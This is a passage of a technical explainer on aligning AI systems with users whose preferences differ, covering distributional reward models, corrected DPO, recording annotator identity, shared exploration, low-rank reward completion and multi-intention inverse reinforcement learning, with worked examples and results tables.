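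The researchers also trained a reward model on pairs of chatbot answers, using simulated labels from three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the average reward. So pooling may order most pairs correctly but still misorder those on which users disagree.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning as a way to find these divisive cases. Instead of one score, the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, representing how the reward varies with the hidden context. In one version it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the chance that a beats b is

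P(a ≻ b) = Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, as before.

Comparisons can contain information about the spread because a divisive answer loses more often to poor answers, and beats good ones more often, than an uncontroversial answer with the same mean. Suppose two answers have a mean of 0, but the uncontroversial one has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the divisive one has a standard deviation of 3. Against a poor answer with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the uncontroversial answer wins 99.8% of the time and the divisive one 74%. Against a good answer with a mean of +2 and the same standard deviation as the poor one, they win 0.2% and 26% of the time, respectively.

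To summarise a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average predicted variance)

The r² value is the share of the variation in scores that the answers explain. The rest is attributed to hidden context, so a lower r² suggests more hidden context.

The researchers' main test used HH-RLHF, a public dataset of chatbot answers in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Mixing the two parts hides which criterion applied to each pair. The researchers then tested reward models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair contained a safe answer and a harmful one. They also measured how often each model picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts.

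| Training data and method | Prefers harmful answer | Picks more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, one score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, one score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, mean and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both, mean and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, ten scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, ten scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

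The cautious versions rate an answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted scores instead of the mean. A harmful answer that scores well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness has a wide spread, so its 1st percentile is low. Without this rule, predicting a spread made the results slightly worse. With it, the ten-score version rated the harmful answer higher in 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the ordinary model. The mean-and-spread version improved by only nine pairs.

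Distributional learning also detected the mixture. In the mean-and-spread version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for both. The ten-score version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because 0.53 came from mixed data in one version and unmixed data in the other, no fixed threshold separates mixed from unmixed data, and developers need a baseline to compare r² with.

In the original dataset, most harmlessness prompts were attempts to elicit harmful behaviour, so a reward model could predict from the prompt which criterion applied. To make this harder, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion. The test therefore shows that the method can find a strong conflict that the researchers deliberately hid, which is easier than finding subtle differences between people.

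### What the spread leaves out

Siththaranjan and colleagues also count one person's inconsistent choices as hidden context, so an answer can have a wide spread either because people want different things or because they find the answer hard to judge. Telling these causes apart still requires retests or similar evidence.

The estimated spread also depends on the method's assumptions. Shirali and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of estimators, anonymous comparisons can't reveal how much the reward gap between two answers varies across users. Distributional learning estimates it by assuming a shape for the score distribution and treating two answers' scores as independent. These assumptions can hide disagreement. If annotators compare two long summaries, those who dislike length will dislike both, but everyone may still choose the better-written one, so the result looks uncontroversial.

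Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) identify a further ambiguity in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation changes no predicted choice, so the individual spreads have no fixed scale, although the ratio r² is unaffected. In their tests, a mean-and-spread model performed about as well as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Its means and spreads were strongly correlated, which suggests that it hadn't separated quality from disagreement.

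They solve this by also asking whether each answer clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. If 84% of judgements put an answer above the low bar and 50% put it above the high one, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If only 69% put it above the low bar and 50% still put it above the high one, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

With one training dataset, this raised accuracy on a public benchmark from 73% to between 78% and 82%. Other AI models supplied the answers to the two questions, so the gain may come partly from those models' knowledge of what makes a good answer, and it doesn't show that the predicted spread matches disagreement among people.

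A mean and standard deviation also can't show whether people form separate camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses a more flexible model that can predict a reward distribution with several peaks. On a dataset with multiple human ratings, disagreement was often clustered or polarised, and the model predicted several peaks more often where people disagreed more.

Knowing that an answer is divisive isn't enough to decide how to treat it, and caution can make things worse. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant has a mean reward of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4. A normal distribution with these values has a 1st percentile of about −9, although nobody loses more than 1 point. The cautious rule would penalise mentioning the grant because a minority values it so highly that the standard deviation is large.

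Even a perfect prediction of the spread for each answer wouldn't show which preferences belong to the same people. In the summary example, one of the three types gives short summaries a 4 and the other two give them 0. A different type gives long summaries a 4, and the other two give those 0. The spreads would be identical if one type gave both lengths a 4 and the other two gave both 0. People who liked short summaries would then be equally happy with long ones, whereas in the original example, serving people well requires knowing which length each person prefers.

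## What to record about who gave each judgement

To find out which preferences belong to the same people, a developer needs some record of who gave each judgement. The developer has to decide to keep this record before collecting the data, because nobody can reliably recover the links afterwards. How much a developer can learn depends on what the dataset records:

| What the dataset records | What a developer can learn |
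|---|---|
| Anonymous choices between two answers | How often each answer beats each other answer |
| The same, with a "no preference" option | How many people have no preference |
| Two judgements linked to the same person | How much of the disagreement is stable |
| A judgement from every user type on every pair | The average reward |
| Dozens of varied judgements linked to each person | What each person cares about |

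*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports that many open preference datasets leave out annotator identities. MultiPref includes them, but HelpSteer2 does not, so the researchers used the index of each HelpSteer2 annotation, from 0 to 5, as a stand-in. This may pick up differences in scoring habits, but if different people filled the same position on different prompts, we can't learn anything about any one person from two judgements in position 3.

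### Why anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average

Suppose that two apartment buildings, Elm Court and Oak Court, each have a cleaning robot. The developer asks residents whether it should vacuum the corridor in the evening or at noon. Each building has two types of resident, who choose according to the Bradley-Terry model:

| | Share of residents | Choose evening | Reward gap, evening minus noon |
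|---|---|---|---|
| Elm Court, majority | 75% | 65% | +0.62 |
| Elm Court, minority | 25% | 5% | −2.94 |
| Oak Court, majority | 75% | 35% | −0.62 |
| Oak Court, minority | 25% | 95% | +2.94 |

Exactly half of the answers in each building favour the evening. But the average reward gap is −0.27 in Elm Court and +0.27 in Oak Court, so on average noon is better in Elm Court and the evening in Oak Court.

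An algorithm that receives only anonymous choices gets the same data from both buildings. If it recommends the evening with probability q, it is right with probability q in Oak Court and 1 − q in Elm Court, so it can't be right more than half the time in both, however many residents answer.

Shirali and colleagues proved this for any number of options and any model in which choice probabilities change smoothly with rewards. One of their proofs starts with an arbitrary population, multiplies everyone's rewards by a large number γ, and adds indifferent people until the original population makes up 1 in γ. The average rewards stay the same, but almost every answer becomes a coin toss. An algorithm that beat guessing for every population would have to find the correct ranking from these coin tosses, whichever ranking that was. This is impossible because the probabilities of its outputs would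 add up to more than 1.

That proof uses a few people with enormous rewards, but the two buildings show that the problem also arises with ordinary ones.

### Asking more without recording identity

Anonymous data can become more informative if people answer a richer question. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) begins with a case in which two-way comparisons are completely uninformative. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and half of the population has the opposite weights to the other half, so every comparison splits 50/50.

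Summaries might differ only in length, scored as 1 for long, 0 for medium and −1 for short. If half of users give length a weight of +3 and half give it −3, every pair of lengths ties when users compare two summaries at a time. The same ties would appear if the weights were +1 and −1, or if nobody cared about length. These populations can be told apart when users pick a favourite from all three, because only 5% choose the medium summary if the weights are ±3, compared with 24% if they are ±1 and 33% if nobody cares.

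The paper uses a theorem from econometrics to show that one three-way choice per person can identify the whole distribution of weights, and therefore the average. The theorem requires that the features vary enough, that people's weights don't influence which questions they get, and that extreme weights are sufficiently rare. It also assumes an unlimited number of people and doesn't establish how many would be enough in practice.

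The test used simulated users who had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and who each made one choice. Training on three-way choices instead of two-way ones raised accuracy from 52% to 58% for one of the opposed groups and from 55% to 58% for the other, but lowered it from 65% to 63% for the remaining group. Policies trained with the true group labels and plenty of data reached between 71% and 77%. Three-way choices helped where the theory predicted, but only modestly, and part of the gain may come from each answer containing more information.

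The paper shows that enough varied two-way choices from one person identify that person's weights. Three-way choices (the "ternary preferences" in the paper's subtitle) are therefore necessary only when each person answers very few questions.

Recording response times is another option that doesn't require identifying people. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology. In this model, evidence drifts randomly towards one option or the other, and the person answers when it reaches a threshold. A larger reward gap between the options makes the drift stronger and the answer faster. Without the response times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

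Response times would distinguish the two buildings. In Elm Court, the people who choose noon include most of the minority with strong preferences, so under the model their answers take about 17% less time on average than answers for the evening. In Oak Court, the evening answers are faster. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time. When choices are coded as +1 and −1, their weighted average equals the average reward gap, whatever the mix of people. The paper also shows how to estimate the threshold from the response times.

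The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, or equivalently, that everyone is equally consistent. A careful person who takes longer over everything would look like someone with mild preferences. The researchers tested the method on synthetic data and on choices between smaller, sooner and larger, later payments, where it did as well as a version that knew the threshold. Decision time is harder to measure when people judge chatbot answers, because they spend much of the time reading. The paper discusses adjusting for time not spent deciding, but standard preference datasets don't yet include response times.

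### Two judgements from the same person

Linking judgements has a privacy cost, since a person's choices can help to identify them. But even two linked judgements reveal something that anonymous two-way choices can't. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, code a choice of one answer as +1 and the other as −1, and let Y and Y′ be one person's answers on two occasions. They define stable disagreement as the variance, across people, of each person's average answer, and prove that

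stable disagreement = Cov(Y, Y′) = 2 × (D_different − D_same)

Here D_different is how often two people disagree and D_same is how often one person disagrees with themselves. In the earlier example of people with opposite rewards, these rates were 33% and 9%, which gives a stable disagreement of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stable disagreement was 0 when everyone had the same reward and the same consistency, but about 0.1 when people shared a reward and differed in consistency, so a positive value doesn't prove that people want different things.

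Repeated answers don't show how many people have no preference. If 70% of anonymous choices favour one answer, the share of people who have no preference and pick at random could be from 0 to 60%. A "no preference" option measures this share directly.

Saravanan and colleagues also calculate how much data would guarantee the right diagnosis. For one question whose true values lie 0.1 from the decision thresholds, 95% confidence would require about 15,000 pairs of repeated answers and 61,000 anonymous answers. These guarantees are pessimistic. In simulations with clearly separated cases, 512 anonymous answers per question and a few dozen of each of the other kinds were enough. Still, no developer could collect this much data for every prompt, so in practice a model has to generalise from some questions to others.

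### Correcting direct preference optimization

Shirali and colleagues use linked judgements to correct a bias in DPO. Suppose an answer's reward is 2 points higher than the alternative's for half of users and 1 point lower for the rest. The average gap is 0.5, which would produce a 62% win rate if everyone had that gap. But the first group chooses the answer 88% of the time and the second 27%, which averages 57.5%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled data would estimate a gap of only 0.30.

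The bias arises because the logistic function is curved. Let Δ_u be user u's reward gap and Δ̄ the average gap. Expanding the function around Δ̄ and averaging over users gives

E_u[ σ(Δ_u) ] ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) · Var_u(Δ_u)

The linear term disappears because people's departures from the average cancel out. DPO in effect keeps only σ(Δ̄). The corrected version includes the variance as well. It replaces Δ̄ with the gap implied by the policy,

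h = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − β log( π(y′) / π_ref(y′) )

and predicts that y will beat y′ with probability

σ(h) + (α/2) · σ″(h) · V

where V is an estimate of the variance. Training then proceeds as in ordinary DPO. Setting α to 0 gives DPO, and setting it to 1 gives the correction that the expansion calls for.

Shirali and colleagues estimate V by training a joint likelihood model on pairs of comparisons judged by the same person. The model predicts the probability that one person would choose a particular answer in both comparisons. The comparisons can be about different prompts, so nobody has to judge the same prompt twice.

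Let p_u be the probability that user u prefers y to y′. Entering this comparison twice gives J₁, the average of p_u². Entering it once as it is and once reversed gives J₂, the average of p_u(1 − p_u). Because J₁ and J₂ add up to the average of p_u, the variance of p_u is J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)². Dividing by the squared slope of the logistic function converts this into an approximate variance of reward gaps:

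V = [ J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² ] / σ′(h)²

In the example, J₁ is 0.424 and J₂ is 0.151, and solving for h gives a corrected gap of 0.51, close to the true 0.5. Some of this accuracy is luck, because the estimated variance is 1.7 instead of 2.25, and this error partly offsets the error in the expansion. Larger reward gaps can make both approximations poor.

An experiment tested the correction in an artificial environment with 40 possible answers and three user types. Ordinary DPO favoured a compromise, although other answers had a higher average reward. With α = 1, the corrected policy already favoured those answers, and higher values of α strengthened the effect.

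Linking two answers from each resident still doesn't remove the impossibility. In both Elm Court and Oak Court, 32% of residents would choose the evening twice in a row, so the data remain identical and the corrected gap is 0. Linking three answers to the question from each resident would distinguish the two, because 21% of residents in Elm Court and 25% in Oak Court would choose the evening all three times.

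### A judgement from every type

Suppose now that the developer knows the user types, the types are equally common, and someone of each type judges every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO can then learn the policy that maximises average reward, subject to the usual KL penalty, by training only on pairs where all types agree.

This works because, in the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of choosing y over y′ are e raised to the power of the reward gap. The odds that every type chooses y, rather than that every type chooses y′, are the product of the individual odds. Multiplying powers of e adds their exponents, so with K types

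P( all choose y | all agree ) = σ( Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K ) = σ( K · Δ̄ )

The loss is −log σ(K · h) when everyone chooses y, −log σ(−K · h) when everyone chooses y′, and zero when they disagree.

We can treat Elm Court as four equally common types, three of which have the same preferences. All four choose the evening 1.4% of the time and noon 4.1% of the time. When they agree, they choose the evening 25% of the time, which corresponds to a total gap of −1.09 and an average gap of −0.27. This is correct, but they agree only 5.4% of the time, so the developer would discard nearly 95% of the data.

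Shirali and colleagues proved that such methods cannot avoid this waste. They considered losses that depend on a pair of answers only through the trained and reference policies. With more than three user types, such a loss can lead to the best policy whatever the rewards are only if it ignores every pair on which the types disagree.

The proof depends on how much each pattern of votes pushes the policy towards one answer. At the correct average gap, these pushes must cancel. Suppose that two of four types are almost certain of their answers and disagree with each other, while the other two are less sure. Nearly all votes are then split, and four patterns are possible. Changing the unsure types' rewards can make some patterns more common and others rarer without changing the average gap. The pushes must cancel for all of these frequencies, which is possible only if each push is zero.

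The theorem limits methods that skip the reward model. A developer can still use every judgement by training a personalised reward model for each type, averaging the models' scores, relabelling the comparisons with the average, and then running DPO. This requires training and storing several models.

To test the loss based on agreement, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on judgements from their three simulated types with different tastes in length. They measured how often the models ordered test pairs by average reward:

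| Training data | Reward model | Policy trained directly |
|---|---|---|
| One judgement per pair, from a random type | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| Unanimous judgements of all three types | 93.9% | 71.7% |

Each improvement means 368 more test pairs in the right order. But the researchers resampled the three types' judgements of each pair until they agreed, which is easy with simulated people but expensive with real ones. The test therefore shows the method's benefit without its main drawback, which is having to discard pairs. The reward model and the directly trained policy also differed by 22 percentage points with either kind of label, so the choice between them mattered far more here than the choice of data.

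### Many people or many judgements each

A developer with a fixed budget can ask a few people many questions or many people a few. Barreto and colleagues study this choice by comparing a reward model's average loss on its training data with its average loss across the whole population. Suppose that m randomly drawn raters give n judgements each. For a reward model chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two losses differ by no more than

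(1 / 3m) · [ g + √( g² + 18 · g · m · (W/n + B) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ)

W measures how much the loss varies from one judgement to another by the same rater, and B measures how much the average loss varies between raters. Asking each rater more questions reduces W/n but not B, so if 100 raters happen to be unusual, asking them more questions won't make the sample more representative.

To see the size of the effect, suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1, that W is 0.05 and B is 0.01, and that the developer wants 95% confidence:

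| Raters | Judgements each | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |

With 100 raters, even unlimited further judgements barely help. For a budget of 10,000 judgements, the bound is lowest when each one comes from a new rater. Barreto and colleagues prove a similar result for the reward model that training selects, which also accounts for how flexible the model is.

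Taken literally, this advice would mean collecting one judgement per person, which would undo the benefit of recording who gave each one. An identifier that appears only once can't link judgements, so the dataset would be effectively anonymous. The bound measures how well the training loss represents the population, but that loss could still be high, and the data could be too sparse to infer anyone's weights.

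Learning a person's weights takes several judgements from that person. Chidambaram and colleagues' result for two-way choices requires at least as many comparisons as there are features, and noisy answers push the number up. Other people's data can reduce the burden, but only to a point. *Preference Completion* (2015) considers users who compare items from a fixed list, with preferences built from r shared features. It proves that each user must make about

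r · (1 + number of items / number of users)

comparisons, and that this is also enough up to logarithmic factors. With 5 features, 1,000 items and 10,000 users, the formula gives 5.5, though the logarithmic factors can raise the number considerably. Adding more users brings it closer to 5 but never below.

The two requirements are compatible if the developer treats a small batch of judgements from one person as a single example. Barreto and colleagues do this with a reward model that uses a batch of each new person's judgements to set that person's weights, then predicts another of their choices. According to the bound, it is then best to recruit as many people as possible, each giving one batch. In simulations, about 30 judgements were enough to fit a new person's weights once the model had learned the shared features. With one more judgement per person to test the prediction, 10,000 judgements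 would cover about 320 people. Ten people giving 1,000 judgements each might be easier to recruit, but their preferences would be a poor guide to everyone else's.

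## Learning the task structure that all users share

Asking people for judgements is slow, and a new user hasn't given any yet. But some of what an agent needs to know is the same for every user. When users differ only in their rewards, actions have the same effects for all of them, and their rewards often depend on the same few features. An agent can learn this shared structure from everyone's data, which leaves only a few numbers to learn about each person.

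### Exploring without a reward function

Suppose a company sells the household robot to many homes with similar kitchens. It can estimate the transition rule by counting:

estimated P(s′ | s, a) = (times that a led from s to s′) / (times that the robot tried a in s)

The formula has no term for the user. If vacuuming cleans the floor 90% of the time, an estimate of that rate from 25 attempts in one home has a standard error of 6 percentage points. Pooling 25 attempts from each of 100 homes reduces the standard error to 0.6 percentage points.

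Counting works only for actions the robot has tried. A robot that has learned to please Ben never vacuums in the evening, so it can't use its records to plan for Ana. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) proposed collecting data that would suit any reward function. The agent first explores without rewards and records what happens. It then receives a reward function and must compute a good policy from the records alone.

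To cover the environment, the algorithm creates a temporary reward for each state and time step, which is 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. It uses ordinary reinforcement learning on each reward to find policies that reach that state. It then runs policies drawn at random from this collection and estimates the transition rule from the results.

Some states are almost impossible to reach, so the algorithm ignores those that no policy reaches with a probability of at least

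δ = ε / (2SH²)

Here S is the number of states, H is the number of steps in an episode, and ε is how far the final policy may fall short of the best total reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so missing a state reduces the total reward by at most H. There are S·H combinations of state and step, so ignoring the rare ones reduces it by at most S·H·δ·H, which is ε/2.

With A actions, learning a good policy for one known reward function takes about S·A·H²/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Jin and colleagues proved that reward-free exploration takes about S times as many. In an environment with 1,000 states, it therefore takes about as many episodes as learning separately for 1,000 users, but any number of further users can then benefit without more exploration.

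The agent needs far fewer episodes if it knows all the reward functions in advance. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, showed that learning good policies for M known reward functions takes about log M times as many episodes as learning one. For 1,000 reward functions, that is a factor of about 7 instead of 1,000. In each episode, their algorithm picks a reward function at random, follows the policy with the highest optimistic estimate for that function, and adds the results to a shared model of the environment. It then compares the optimistic estimates with cautious ones based on fresh data. It picks reward functions with a large gap between the two more often, so that it explores where more data is still needed.

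### Filling in the reward matrix

Developers rarely know users' reward functions in advance, so they have to learn them too. We can arrange the rewards in a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each state-action pair. If everyone's rewards are weighted sums of the same r features, this matrix has rank at most r, and a small sample of its entries can be enough to infer the rest.

Suppose that household chores differ only in how much cleaning they involve, so that one feature describes them all. Rewards are relative to waiting, and the robot has learned five of the nine:

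| | Vacuum | Sweep | Mop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | −4 | ? | −6 |
| Chloe | ? | 0.5 | ? |

In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row. Ben's −4 for vacuuming is −2 times Ana's reward, so his whole row must be −2 times hers. His reward for sweeping is therefore −2, and Ana's reward for mopping is 3. Chloe's reward for sweeping is half of Ana's, so her rewards are 1 for vacuuming and 1.5 for mopping.

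Which entries are known matters as well as how many. If the robot had no data on Chloe, no amount of data on Ana and Ben could fill in her row. The common baseline also matters, because comparisons don't reveal each person's zero point, and adding a different constant to each row can raise the rank by one.

Nagaraj, Kowshik and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-User Reinforcement Learning with Low Rank Rewards*, turned this idea into a method for tasks with several steps. The difficulty is that an agent can't look up an entry of the matrix. To find out what Ben thinks of mopping when the battery is low, the robot has to get into that situation in Ben's home. The method has four phases:

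1. **Explore without rewards.** The agent learns the transition rule by reward-free exploration, choosing a random user for each episode.
2. **Sample the reward matrix.** It aims to observe each entry with the same small probability. Using what it learned from exploration, it plans policies that reach the state-action pairs that still lack samples, and stops when it has enough.
3. **Complete the matrix.** It finds the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm that matches the samples. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and minimising it tends to produce a low rank. Pairs that were too hard to reach get a reward of 0.
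4. **Plan for each user.** It combines each user's completed row with the shared knowledge of the environment.

Sampling and completing the matrix require someone to collect the users' rewards in one place, but exploration does not.

### How much sharing saves

With N users, learning each user's task separately takes a number of episodes proportional to N·S·A. In the introduction to their paper, Nagaraj and colleagues give N + S·A for their method. For 1,000 users, 1,000 states and 10 actions, this is 11,000 instead of 10 million, before rank, horizon, accuracy and logarithmic factors. But that figure covers only the learning of rewards. Their theorem adds a term for exploration, proportional to S²·A:

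| Leading term | 1,000 users | 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Separate learning, N·S·A | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Shared exploration, S²·A | 10 million | 10 million |
| Shared reward learning, N + S·A | 11,000 | 110,000 |

The terms for separate learning and exploration are also multiplied by H²/ε², and the term for reward learning by r·H/ε. With 1,000 users, exploration alone takes as much data as learning every task separately. Sharing reduces the total substantially only when users far outnumber states, and with 100,000 users the reduction is about a hundredfold. Sharing looks better than this if human feedback is the main expense, because exploration requires no judgements and the company could do it in a test kitchen.

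The logarithmic factors can also eliminate the saving. The theorem specifies the probability with which the agent should sample each entry. If we set its unspecified constants to 1 and assume 10 steps and 95% confidence, this probability is 49% for a rank-one matrix with 1,000 users and 10,000 state-action pairs. With rank two it would exceed 50%, and the guarantee would no longer apply. For a million users and a million pairs, it is 0.2% at rank one. The guarantee is most useful for very large systems, although smaller systems may do better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

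*Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Guo and Moothedath, 2026) tested a follow-up method on 100 simulated tasks in an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions. Each state-action pair had 100 known features, and the rewards depended on only two combinations of them. In every state, half of the actions had the same uninformative features. Agents that explored by choosing actions at random estimated the rewards poorly, because many of their observations repeated the same measurement. Planned exploration gave much better estimates with the same statistical method.

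The simulation shows that the choice of data matters, but Guo and Moothedath's theorem doesn't establish that sharing reduces the amount of data needed. The theorem requires more observations from each task than there are features. Since the rewards contain no noise, that many well-chosen observations would already determine each task's weights separately. Nagaraj and colleagues do prove that sharing reduces the data needed when rewards are built from known features, although they warn that parts of the computation may be impractically slow.

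### Demonstrations by people with different aims

People can also show the robot what they want, for example by steering it themselves for a few evenings. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from such demonstrations. A common model assumes that the probability of a demonstration τ rises exponentially with its reward:

P(τ | θ) = exp( θ · φ(τ) ) / Z

Here φ(τ) is the sum of the features along the demonstration, θ contains the user weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This extends the Bradley-Terry model from two options to every possible demonstration.

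Fitting one θ to demonstrations by people with different aims has the same problem as fitting one reward model to pooled comparisons. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, instead sorted unlabelled demonstrations into clusters, each with its own reward function. They used expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, write the expectation step as

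β_ij = Ψ_j · P(τ_i | θ_j) / Σ_k Ψ_k · P(τ_i | θ_k)

where β_ij is the probability that demonstration i belongs to cluster j, and Ψ_j is the share of demonstrations in that cluster. The maximization step refits each cluster's weights, counting demonstration i in proportion to β_ij, and sets Ψ_j to the average of β_ij.

Suppose that there are two equally common clusters, one whose members vacuum on 80% of evenings and one whose members vacuum on 30%. Someone who vacuums on the first three of four evenings would do so with probability 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.102 in the first cluster and 0.3³ × 0.7 = 0.019 in the second. The expectation step therefore puts this person in the first cluster with a probability of 84%. For someone who vacuums on only one of four evenings, the probability is 6%. If these are the only two demonstrations, the maximization step changes the first cluster's rate of vacuuming to

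(0.84 × 3 + 0.06 × 1) / (0.84 × 4 + 0.06 × 4) = 72%

This lowers its estimated reward gap between vacuuming and waiting from 1.39 to 0.93. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. The result may not be the best solution, so trying several starting points is sensible.

Recording who gave each demonstration helps here too. If the same person gave two demonstrations, each with three evenings of vacuuming, and we assume that people stay in one cluster, the probability that they belong to the first cluster rises from 84% to 97%.

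The developer may not know how many aims there are. Rajasekaran and colleagues handle this with a Dirichlet-process model, which allows a demonstration to start a new cluster. Before looking at what a demonstration contains, the model gives it these probabilities:

P(join cluster k) = M_k / (M − 1 + α)

P(start a new cluster) = α / (M − 1 + α)

M is the total number of demonstrations, M_k is the number of other demonstrations in cluster k, and α controls how readily new clusters form. If 20 other demonstrations form clusters of 12 and 8 and α is 1, the probabilities are 57% for the first cluster, 38% for the second and 5% for a new one. The model then multiplies each probability by how likely the demonstration is under that cluster's reward function.

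*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) combined this approach with a neural network that learns features shared by all clusters. Each cluster has its own linear function of those features. In simulated grid worlds with one to six aims, inferring the number of clusters worked better than wrongly fixing it at two or five.

Instead of using clusters, *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) gave each demonstration its own reward function and assumed that these functions came from a common distribution, which the data help to estimate. Suppose users' weights for noise follow a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a variance of 1. If Ben's own demonstrations suggest −4 with a variance of 3, the combined estimate is −1.75. With ten times as much data from Ben, it would be about −3.3.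 The shared distribution prevents overreacting to a few demonstrations, but it also makes unusual people look more typical than they are.

### When a cluster is not an aim

Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when the assumed number of aims is wrong. They trained policies for simulated robots with three or six aims and collected 100 demonstrations from each policy. An existing method, Ess-InfoGAIL, learns the clusters and rewards together and needs the number of clusters in advance. Their own method, CoMI-IRL, first groups demonstrations by how similar the movements are and then learns a reward function for each group. The scores below measure how well the clusters match the true aims, with 1 for a perfect match:

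| Method | Pusher, 6 aims | Hopper, 3 aims | Reacher, 6 aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ess-InfoGAIL, assuming 3 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL, assuming 6 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL, assuming 12 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| CoMI-IRL, number inferred | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Ess-InfoGAIL did best on each task when run with the right number of clusters. On Pusher and Hopper, the demonstrations were easy to separate, and a standard clustering algorithm given that number also scored 1.00.

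On Reacher, a simulated arm that reaches for targets, CoMI-IRL found twelve clusters instead of six because it separated arms with the elbow up from arms with the elbow down. The true reward depended only on how close the fingertip was to the target. Splitting every aim cleanly into two equal halves would score 0.84, so the method may have made no other mistakes. The reward functions learned for single clusters were on average 0.71 from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Combining the two clusters for each aim reduced this to 0.54.

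The same could happen with people. Two residents who want the same clean floor might steer the robot around the table in opposite directions, and a clustering method could treat them as two user types. Asking each resident to compare the two routes would show whether they prefer one.

One person may also pursue several aims in a single demonstration. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) therefore infers an aim for each step rather than for the whole demonstration. There is less evidence from real people. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes earlier work that used expectation-maximization to sort students by their learning behaviour. It notes that this work relied on 17 discrete features and, like most methods for several aims, can't handle large continuous state spaces.

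Even a perfect clustering leaves some doubt about the rewards. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known result about people whose choices follow a softened version of the best policy. Their policy π would be the same under every reward function of the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

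where λ measures how much they vary their actions and v can assign any number to each state. If Ana keeps sending the robot to its dock, she might like to see it there or she might want it charged for later. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in her current home, but they could lead to different policies in a home with a different charger.

Rolland and colleagues show that demonstrations from two environments can determine the reward function up to a constant, if the people share that function and the environments differ in the right ways. When everyone shares one environment, the transition rule is easier to learn, but this source of evidence about rewards is lost. Some ambiguity remains however many environments there are. For example, if the robot can't affect the weather, no demonstration can show whether Ana is happier on dry days, but the robot doesn't need to know this to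 choose actions on her behalf.

### How sharing fails

All these savings depend on users sharing the structure. A developer can check that they do by fitting the shared model to part of the data and measuring its errors on the rest, separately for each user.

If the environments differ, the shared model predicts the wrong consequences. Suppose vacuuming uses a third of the battery on wooden floors and two thirds on carpet, and half of the homes have carpet. The shared model gives each outcome a 50% chance in every home, which is right on average, but in any one home the same outcome occurs every time. A model fitted to one home alone would predict the next state in that home's held-out data much better than the shared model. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest using other information about users to group them, with a separate transition rule for each group.

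This problem is probably more serious for recommender systems than for robots. Nagaraj and colleagues give the example of a viewer who watches a video about astrophysics and then wants more. Another viewer might be bored by it. If the state includes the viewer's interests, the same recommendation changes the state differently for different people, so they don't share a transition rule.

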